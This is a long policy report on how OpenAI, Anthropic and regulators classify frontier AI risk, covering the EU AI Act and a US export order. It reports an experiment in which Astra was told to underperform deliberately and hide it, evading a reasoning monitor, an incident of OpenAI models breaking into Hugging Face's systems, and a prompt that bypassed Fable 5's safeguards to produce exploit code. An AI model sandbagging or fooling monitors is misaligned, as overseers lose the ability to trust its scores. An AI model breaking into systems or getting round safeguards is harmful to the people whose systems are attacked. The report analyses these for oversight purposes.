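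For customers, OpenAI limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because of the safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known type of defensive work with standard access, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A second monitor watches for harmful actions that no user requested and can stop a task midway. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitor could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

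A stronger measure in the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed development of Astra but did not stop it. It paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

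Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads the framework. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. When it made the finding, it already had new controls in place that it judged sufficient. On the other hand, its posts in August and September list particular controls but no general Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and on 18 August the update was still a plan. During those weeks, the precautionary wording let OpenAI choose which controls to apply, whereas a firm finding would have required the halt it had already committed to in writing.

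### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, was available only to vetted partners. The system card's summary warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but finds that the model does not reach CB-2.

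The two statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model can help experts without replacing them. For example, a government weapons programme that already employs skilled virologists could use Mythos 5 to search the literature, compare designs and save months of work, which is significant uplift. But if the virologists still have to reject the model's bad plans and correct its mistakes, the programme still needs them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could speed up such teams and materially improve their chances of success, but could not replace most forms of world-class expertise.

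The best evidence on the other side came from an exercise in plant biology. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

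Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had eliminated the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Because every team had the model, the exercise also did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Other results were evidence against a CB-2 classification. Five teams tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts found that Mythos 5 recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones. Its answers were too optimistic, its designs tended to be complicated, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work,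 so the finding could overstate or understate the model's capability.

Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for earlier models and said that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", so the wording of the threshold mattered a great deal. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can "enable an expert" to develop a novel threat, which is closer to what Anthropic found. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of that level, because speeding up an expert's work is less than enabling it. But Anthropic decided that the model did not meet its own threshold mainly because the model cannot replace the expert, and that reason would not have settled the question under OpenAI's rule.

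Anthropic added controls even though the model had not crossed the threshold. New classifiers block advanced biology requests to Fable 5 and can pass them to an older, less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could still have a significant chance of getting the model's abilities without these protections, for example by stealing its files, but did not believe such states were currently prioritizing this. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

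In the card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It kept the same biological safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September.

### What a laboratory trial can show

Most of the evidence for these classifications comes from questions, computer tasks and written plans. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. They assigned 153 people to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

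The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI of about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that these models turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out that they doubled a low success rate.

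The trial suggests that, for ChatGPT agent's generation of models, high scores on virology questions overstate what a novice can do at the bench with their help. It supports reading the agent's High rating as a precaution, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong to take it. The threshold is "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021, and the trial could have missed a modest improvement that might count as meaningful if enough people tried.

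The result is much weaker evidence about Astra or Mythos 5, which are about a year newer. Novices may also get less from a model than a determined attacker would, since Anthropic found that getting a model's best scientific work still takes skill in both the science and the use of AI. A trial of novices cannot test CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which concern experts and well-resourced teams. Anthropic's trial on novel chemical weapons compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

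### The argument over precautionary classification

The case for precaution is that classifying a model too low can do more harm than classifying it too high. If a developer wrongly places a model in a high class, some biologists and security researchers get needless refusals, and the company spends money on unnecessary monitoring. If it wrongly places the model in a low class, the model may help someone carry out an attack before anyone discovers the mistake. A laboratory trial can also take longer than the time between two model releases. OpenAI's score on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for hacking.

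OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably, which weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly.

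The objection is that a precautionary class hides what the developer has found, as can easily happen in a document like Astra's card. In the summary, OpenAI says it "determined" that Astra reaches Critical for hacking and High for biology, as if the two conclusions were equally firm. A few paragraphs later, in the detailed discussion, it calls the biology rating precautionary and open to revision. OpenAI had watched the model break into a browser, while its evidence for biology was test scores that counted refusals as correct.

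Anthropic's wording shifted in a similar way. In June it said it was difficult to be fully confident that a model had crossed CB-1, and that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as though it had. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A reader cannot tell from these statements whether Anthropic had learned something new or only dropped a qualification.

Classifying a model as a precaution can also reduce the developer's incentive to find out what it can do. Anthropic says in its card that once it has adequate protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This is a sensible use of Anthropic's time, since the protections apply either way, but it is less satisfactory for a government that wants to know what the model can do, especially if another developer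 might build a similar model without the same protections. And once every leading model gets the same class by default, the class can't be used to identify which models are more dangerous.

The objection is mainly to poor reporting, so better reporting could answer it. A developer can apply the stricter controls and still state separately what its tests found, what they could not exclude and what evidence would change its mind. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra came close to this. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and in September it said Astra had met it and described the tests that led to that conclusion.

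### Who can rewrite the rules

Each company can change its own framework, including the parts that would restrict it. Anthropic's RSP once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

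The new version also introduced regular Risk Reports on all of Anthropic's models, which give outsiders more to examine. By June the company was using version 3.3, so anyone checking whether it kept its commitments needs to know which version applied at the time. Revisions can widen a threshold as well as narrow it. When Anthropic rewrote one of its thresholds for autonomous AI, it said the new wording would probably cover several of its past models.

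OpenAI has made comparable changes. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as the company no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address it through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The updated framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

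Developers have good reasons to revise these documents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when its highest thresholds described models that did not exist. Experience with Astra should produce better rules than guesswork did. But a developer learns most about a threshold as its own model approaches it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from moving the threshold.

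Outside critics have focused on how little the rules specify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the standard for High safeguards "super vague". It approved of the general direction of the measures against misuse but said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough, and it found the security principles impossible to evaluate and lacking in accountability. The criticism still applied to Astra. OpenAI published far more about its safeguards than the framework's broad requirements called for, including refusal rates and the results of outside attempts to break them. But the safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own leadership decided what was sufficient.

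## The European Union's systemic-risk class

OpenAI and Anthropic can revise their own thresholds but not those in the European Union's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its heaviest duties for such models apply to a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

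The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider, which is usually the developer. The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. As under a company's own framework, the provider first judges where its model belongs, but under the Act the Commission can overrule it.

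### How a model enters the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the basic test as whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The bar therefore rises each time a better model appears, so a model that met it in 2024 might be well below it in 2026. The Act does not specify a benchmark or a required score.

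Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data, as well as the main training run. A provider that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 8 × 10^23 for artificial data and 4 × 10^23 for fine-tuning reaches 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

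A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP falls outside the presumption but still belongs in the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider must still notify the Commission. This formally covers the capable models that a compute threshold misses, but the provider of an efficient model would have to decide for itself whether the model qualifies. It would have no official score to check against and an obvious interest in deciding that the model does not.

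The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its training compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of people and businesses that use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Article 51 covers models with equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, so the Commission could designate a widely used model that is not among the most capable.

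### Notification and the argument for an exception

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact test or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can fall before training begins. For example, a company that plans to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can calculate in advance that the run will take about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP.

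The provider may include with its notification an argument that the model is an exception. The argument must show that, because of the model's "specific characteristics", the model does not present systemic risks even though it meets the test. The Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can succeed by proving that its model lacks those capabilities. An argument that relied instead on a filter in the provider's own app would probably be weak, because the filter is a safeguard and not a characteristic of the model.

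Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers can submit information about a model's actual or expected capabilities, including measured or forecast benchmark results. Forecasts matter because the model may not exist yet when the two-week deadline passes. They are also easy to get wrong, and a provider that wants to stay out of the class has no reason to predict high scores.

The burden of proof is on the provider. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class. This burden is easier to meet than that of ruling out a dangerous ability, which requires a developer to exclude every better way of testing for it. The provider only has to show that its model trails the leading models when testers give all of them the same tools and budget. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently, and whose model is far behind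 on every major test, should be able to show this.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission designated by decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and the provider must wait at least six months after the designation to make it. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this reassessment only for designated models, not for models that entered the class through a provider's own notification. This omission is strange because a model above 10^25 FLOP will eventually fall behind the most advanced ones, but its training compute will never go down.

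### A model advertised as the best

Suppose a fictional provider, Quillon, trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission and argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Four months later, it launches the model as "the most capable AI model on the market".

Read literally, the two statements contradict each other. A model more capable than all its rivals meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Both statements can be true only if they are about different things.

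The dates may explain it, since Quillon may have relied on a forecast it made before training finished, and the model may have turned out better than expected. If so, the argument was honest when Quillon made it, but the company cannot keep relying on it because the finished model meets the capability test itself. On a plain reading of Article 52, Quillon has two weeks to notify the Commission again.

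The advertisement might also refer to a single skill. If Quillon's model is the best at programming and mediocre at everything else, "most capable" is an exaggeration, but the argument to the Commission may still be sound. The Act does not specify how many of the leading models' capabilities a model has to match, so the strength of that argument is hard to judge.

A third possibility is that Quillon tested the model in two different ways. The marketing team may have allowed large token budgets and several attempts. The team that wrote to the Commission may have allowed one attempt and a small budget, then compared the results with rivals' best published scores. Each score could be accurate, but the comparison would make Quillon's model look weaker than it is.

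If nothing of this kind explains the difference, Quillon has either exaggerated to its customers or understated the model's abilities to the Commission. Companies often exaggerate in advertisements, so the Commission cannot tell which from the advertisement alone. But the advertisement gives it good reason to ask for the test results behind the slogan. Quillon has to prove the exception, so any remaining doubt counts against the company.

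### Scoring models against a reference model

The Commission could settle such cases more easily if it had an agreed way to measure high-impact capabilities. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, managed a group of 15 outside experts who worked on this and related questions. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published their six studies in October and expected them to inform policy under the Act, but they do not represent the Commission's position.

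*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmark results into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. Regulators would choose a reference model they consider just advanced enough for the class, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

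To find the weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the results of 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single combination captured 69% of the variation. The resulting formula multiplies each benchmark result, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, by the weight below, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

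| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The study uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an illustrative reference. GPT-4o scores 0.99, and eight of the other 32 models score higher. According to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025.

The formula can exclude a model with a single outstanding skill. Suppose Quillon's model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA-diamond, 45% on MATH-level-5 and 98% on HumanEval. Its programming score is higher than that of any of the 33 models, but its combined score is only about 0.85, so it would fall outside the class. A regulator worried about hacking might object, because an average of general abilities can hide the one ability that makes a model dangerous.

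Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking of models depended on the benchmarks they chose. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes but called the analysis preliminary.

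That conclusion is too strong for a method meant to sort models into two groups. Among 33 models, a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. Swaps at the top or bottom of the ranking don't affect classification, but a swap near the reference model can change a company's legal duties. Mistral Large, a French model, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. About 1.6 percentage points more on the science questions would have put it in the systemic-risk class.

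The study also shows how badly a poor test setup can distort the classification. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 models, below a much smaller and older model from Meta, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The study describes this as a failure of elicitation, and the ranking was plainly implausible. A less extreme failure in a less famous model could easily go unnoticed.

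A provider could also cause such a failure on purpose. The study proposes testing in stages to save money, with no further tests for a model that scores below an illustrative 65% on MMLU-Pro. A provider whose model would score just above that threshold could avoid the remaining tests by lowering the score slightly. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest prescribing the test procedure in detail, banning providers from training on the test questions, and using the regulator's result if the regulator gets a substantially higher score with the same methods. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage cheating, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers.

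Reputation would deter deliberate under-testing only if customers saw the low score. A provider could send weak results to the Commission in confidence and publish strong ones on its website without harming its reputation with customers. The detailed test procedure is a better protection, although according to the study, under-testing would be easier with models that carry out long tasks using tools, because their results depend more on the surrounding software.

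The study recommends that regulators update the benchmarks, the reference model and the test instructions every six months. They would need to because, as the study notes, HumanEval may have become too easy by May 2025 to separate the leading models. Regular updates would also let older models leave the class as the leading models improved, which the compute threshold does not allow.

### Scoring tasks by human difficulty

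In a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address whether a model is general-purpose at all, which it must be to fall in the systemic-risk class. They object to simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A score of 80% on an easy test may show less ability than a score of 40% on a hard one. They propose measuring every task on a common scale based on how many people could do it.

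The method covers four broad abilities: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It starts with ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written criteria to rate how much of each ability a task requires. For example, a logic puzzle might require a lot of reasoning and very little searching.

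The testers then measure one ability at a time. To measure reasoning at level 3, they use tasks that demand level-3 reasoning and no more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a model doesn't fail because of, say, its vocabulary. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon follows the same principle, but with hours of human work instead of levels of difficulty.

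Burden and colleagues suggest giving the levels a meaning outside the test by calibrating them so that about one person in 10^L can do a task at level L. About 1 person in 100 could do a level-2 task, and about 1 in 1,000 a level-3 task. Checking a level-5 task directly would take around 100,000 volunteers, which is impractical, so for hard tasks they propose testing people on easier ones and extrapolating, with some help from experts. The top of the scale, where the best models are, would therefore rest partly on a statistical guess. The calibration also depends on who the volunteers are, because testing a physics problem on physics graduates would make it look easier than it is for most people.

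The study compares three kinds of average for turning the scores for separate abilities into one decision. They differ in how much a low score reduces the result. For a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 4.0, the geometric mean is about 3.3 and the harmonic mean is 2.5. With a threshold of 3, this model would fail only on the harmonic mean.

For the 15 real models in the study's sensitivity analysis, the choice of average made little difference because each model's abilities were fairly even, but changing the threshold had a large effect. With any of the three averages, eight models scored at least 3.5, four scored at least 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 scored at least 4.5. The study also counted how many abilities reached the threshold, and found that requiring one more or one fewer could change the result for several models. It suggests three out of four as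 a possible rule.

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of around 4.0 fits the intuitive idea of a general-purpose model, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own table, so a strict threshold of 4.0 would exclude it. Hobbhahn and colleagues used the same model to illustrate the boundary of the systemic-risk class, which is supposed to contain the most advanced general-purpose models. If both example thresholds were applied, GPT-4o would be just advanced enough for the systemic-risk class but would not count as a general-purpose model. Neither study proposes its figures as law, but the conflict shows how much would depend on the numbers officials chose.

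### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

For now, the compute threshold mostly determines in practice which models fall into the class, and it reflects the technology of 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

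Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds, or add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. It would make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the EU governments can block. The Commission has acknowledged in its guidance that it may adjust or supplement the threshold.

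An outdated threshold is more tolerable because a provider can argue that its unremarkable model should be excepted from the systemic-risk class. But Article 52 describes a successful argument as exceptional. If tens of models cross the threshold and only a handful are among the most advanced, exceptions should become the norm, and the Commission would have to examine test results for many ordinary models.

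Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce that work, but it would exclude some efficient and powerful models along with the mediocre ones. Adding a capability test like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would address both problems, though classification would lose the predictability that made a compute threshold attractive.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, an objection that changing the threshold would not resolve. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk is the risk that one failure will spread through a connected system, and a fairly small bank can start a crisis. An AI model of average ability could pose a similar risk if hundreds of employers and lenders relied on it and it made the same biased decision for all of them. A huge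 model that few people use might pose much less risk of this kind.

The Act is not quite as narrow as this criticism suggests, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact, and Annex XIII includes the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, is about that criterion. Hacker and colleagues reply that the annex is still tied to a definition centred on the most advanced models, which is a fair reading of the wording. But a class built around reach would address a different problem, dependence on a few suppliers, and would do little about a new model that can hack into hospitals but has hardly any users.

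### Model reports under the Code of Practice

A model's classification determines whether its provider has to assess risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025, sets out how a provider can do so. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

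A signatory to that chapter sends two kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One is a framework that explains how the provider will assess and limit systemic risks, much like those OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. The other is a model report for each model, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. In it the provider describes the model and its capabilities, explains how it tested for systemic risks and what it found, lists its safeguards, and says why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

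A model report therefore contains much of what a system card does, but it is written for a regulator. Providers need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the full report with what the company tells its customers, but the AI Office can. If Quillon signed the Code and its model stayed in the class, officials could compare its report with its advertisements and ask about any test result that appeared in only one of them.

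### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. The Commission now has three main tools.

The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so officials can find out what records exist before they demand them. In Quillon's case, a good request would cover the results behind both the slogan and the argument for an exception, and the prompts, tools and budgets used for each.

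Under *Article 92*, the Commission can also test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check whether a provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. The Commission can demand this access at every level available to the provider's own employees.

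Providers must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder an evaluation. An evaluator with an employee's access could test the model without its filters and with a larger budget than ordinary users get. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that it cannot see what they tested.

The third tool is a fine, which *Article 101* caps at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested. When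 it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

Article 101 does not mention public statements. If Quillon told the Commission the truth but exaggerated in its advertisement, the exaggeration is not in itself a ground for a fine under this article. Quillon could be fined for giving the Commission selected results to make the model look weak, even if its slogan was accurate. The words "incomplete" and "misleading" cover a provider that reports only correct figures but leaves out the better test.

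The phrase about misleading information appears in the same clause as the failure to answer a request under Article 91, so a provider might claim that the phrase covers only answers to such requests, not an argument volunteered with its notification. The Commission can avoid that dispute by formally requesting the same information. If the provider repeats a misleading statement in its answer, the clause clearly applies.

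Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which must be correct, complete and not misleading. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. It can reopen a case if it relied on misleading information when closing it. In urgent cases, it can act before opening formal fine proceedings, and can temporarily keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

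Outsiders will find it hard to follow how the Commission uses these powers. Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish its information requests, so a provider can receive one without its customers or investors hearing of it. Providers may also have good reasons to keep their answers confidential, since a full description of a hacking test could help an attacker.

A designation should be easier to confirm, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. One unofficial website describes a designation by decision in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The class may contain models even if the Commission has never designated one, because a model enters it by meeting the test in Article 51. If a provider notifies the Commission and doesn't contest the classification, the Commission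 has no reason to issue a decision.

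## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company can use the AI Act to work out in advance whether its model is likely to fall in the systemic-risk class. Anthropic had no such rule to consult when the United States Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models on 12 June 2026, in a letter that took effect immediately. The letter named the models but set no capability threshold. The department withdrew the restrictions 18 days later.

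### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, passed hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model to the public.

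At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

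Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to give the rest of its partners access to Mythos 5.

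### How using a model can count as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can issue one privately and without public consultation. BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

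He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

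Under American law, releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident of the United States, that counts as exporting the design to India, even if the engineer never leaves Texas.

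It is much less clear that using a model releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that place remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests its members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

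*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling. The model's weights fit export-control law most clearly, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. The model's answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use an item that is already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks, but Lutnick's letter identified no such item. A control on access to the running model has the weakest legal basis, and it is the one that forced Anthropic to shut the models down.

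Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had warned of this danger and launched Fable 5 with a classifier to detect it. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

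The scope of the order is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries. He may have reasoned that a spy can open an account anywhere under a false name, but he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

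### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings.

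At a House hearing in July, BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on officials' own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing body in the same department. It is unclear from his reported answers whether CAISI had tested Amazon's method before Lutnick sent the letter.

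Both sides accept that the safeguards missed something but disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work.

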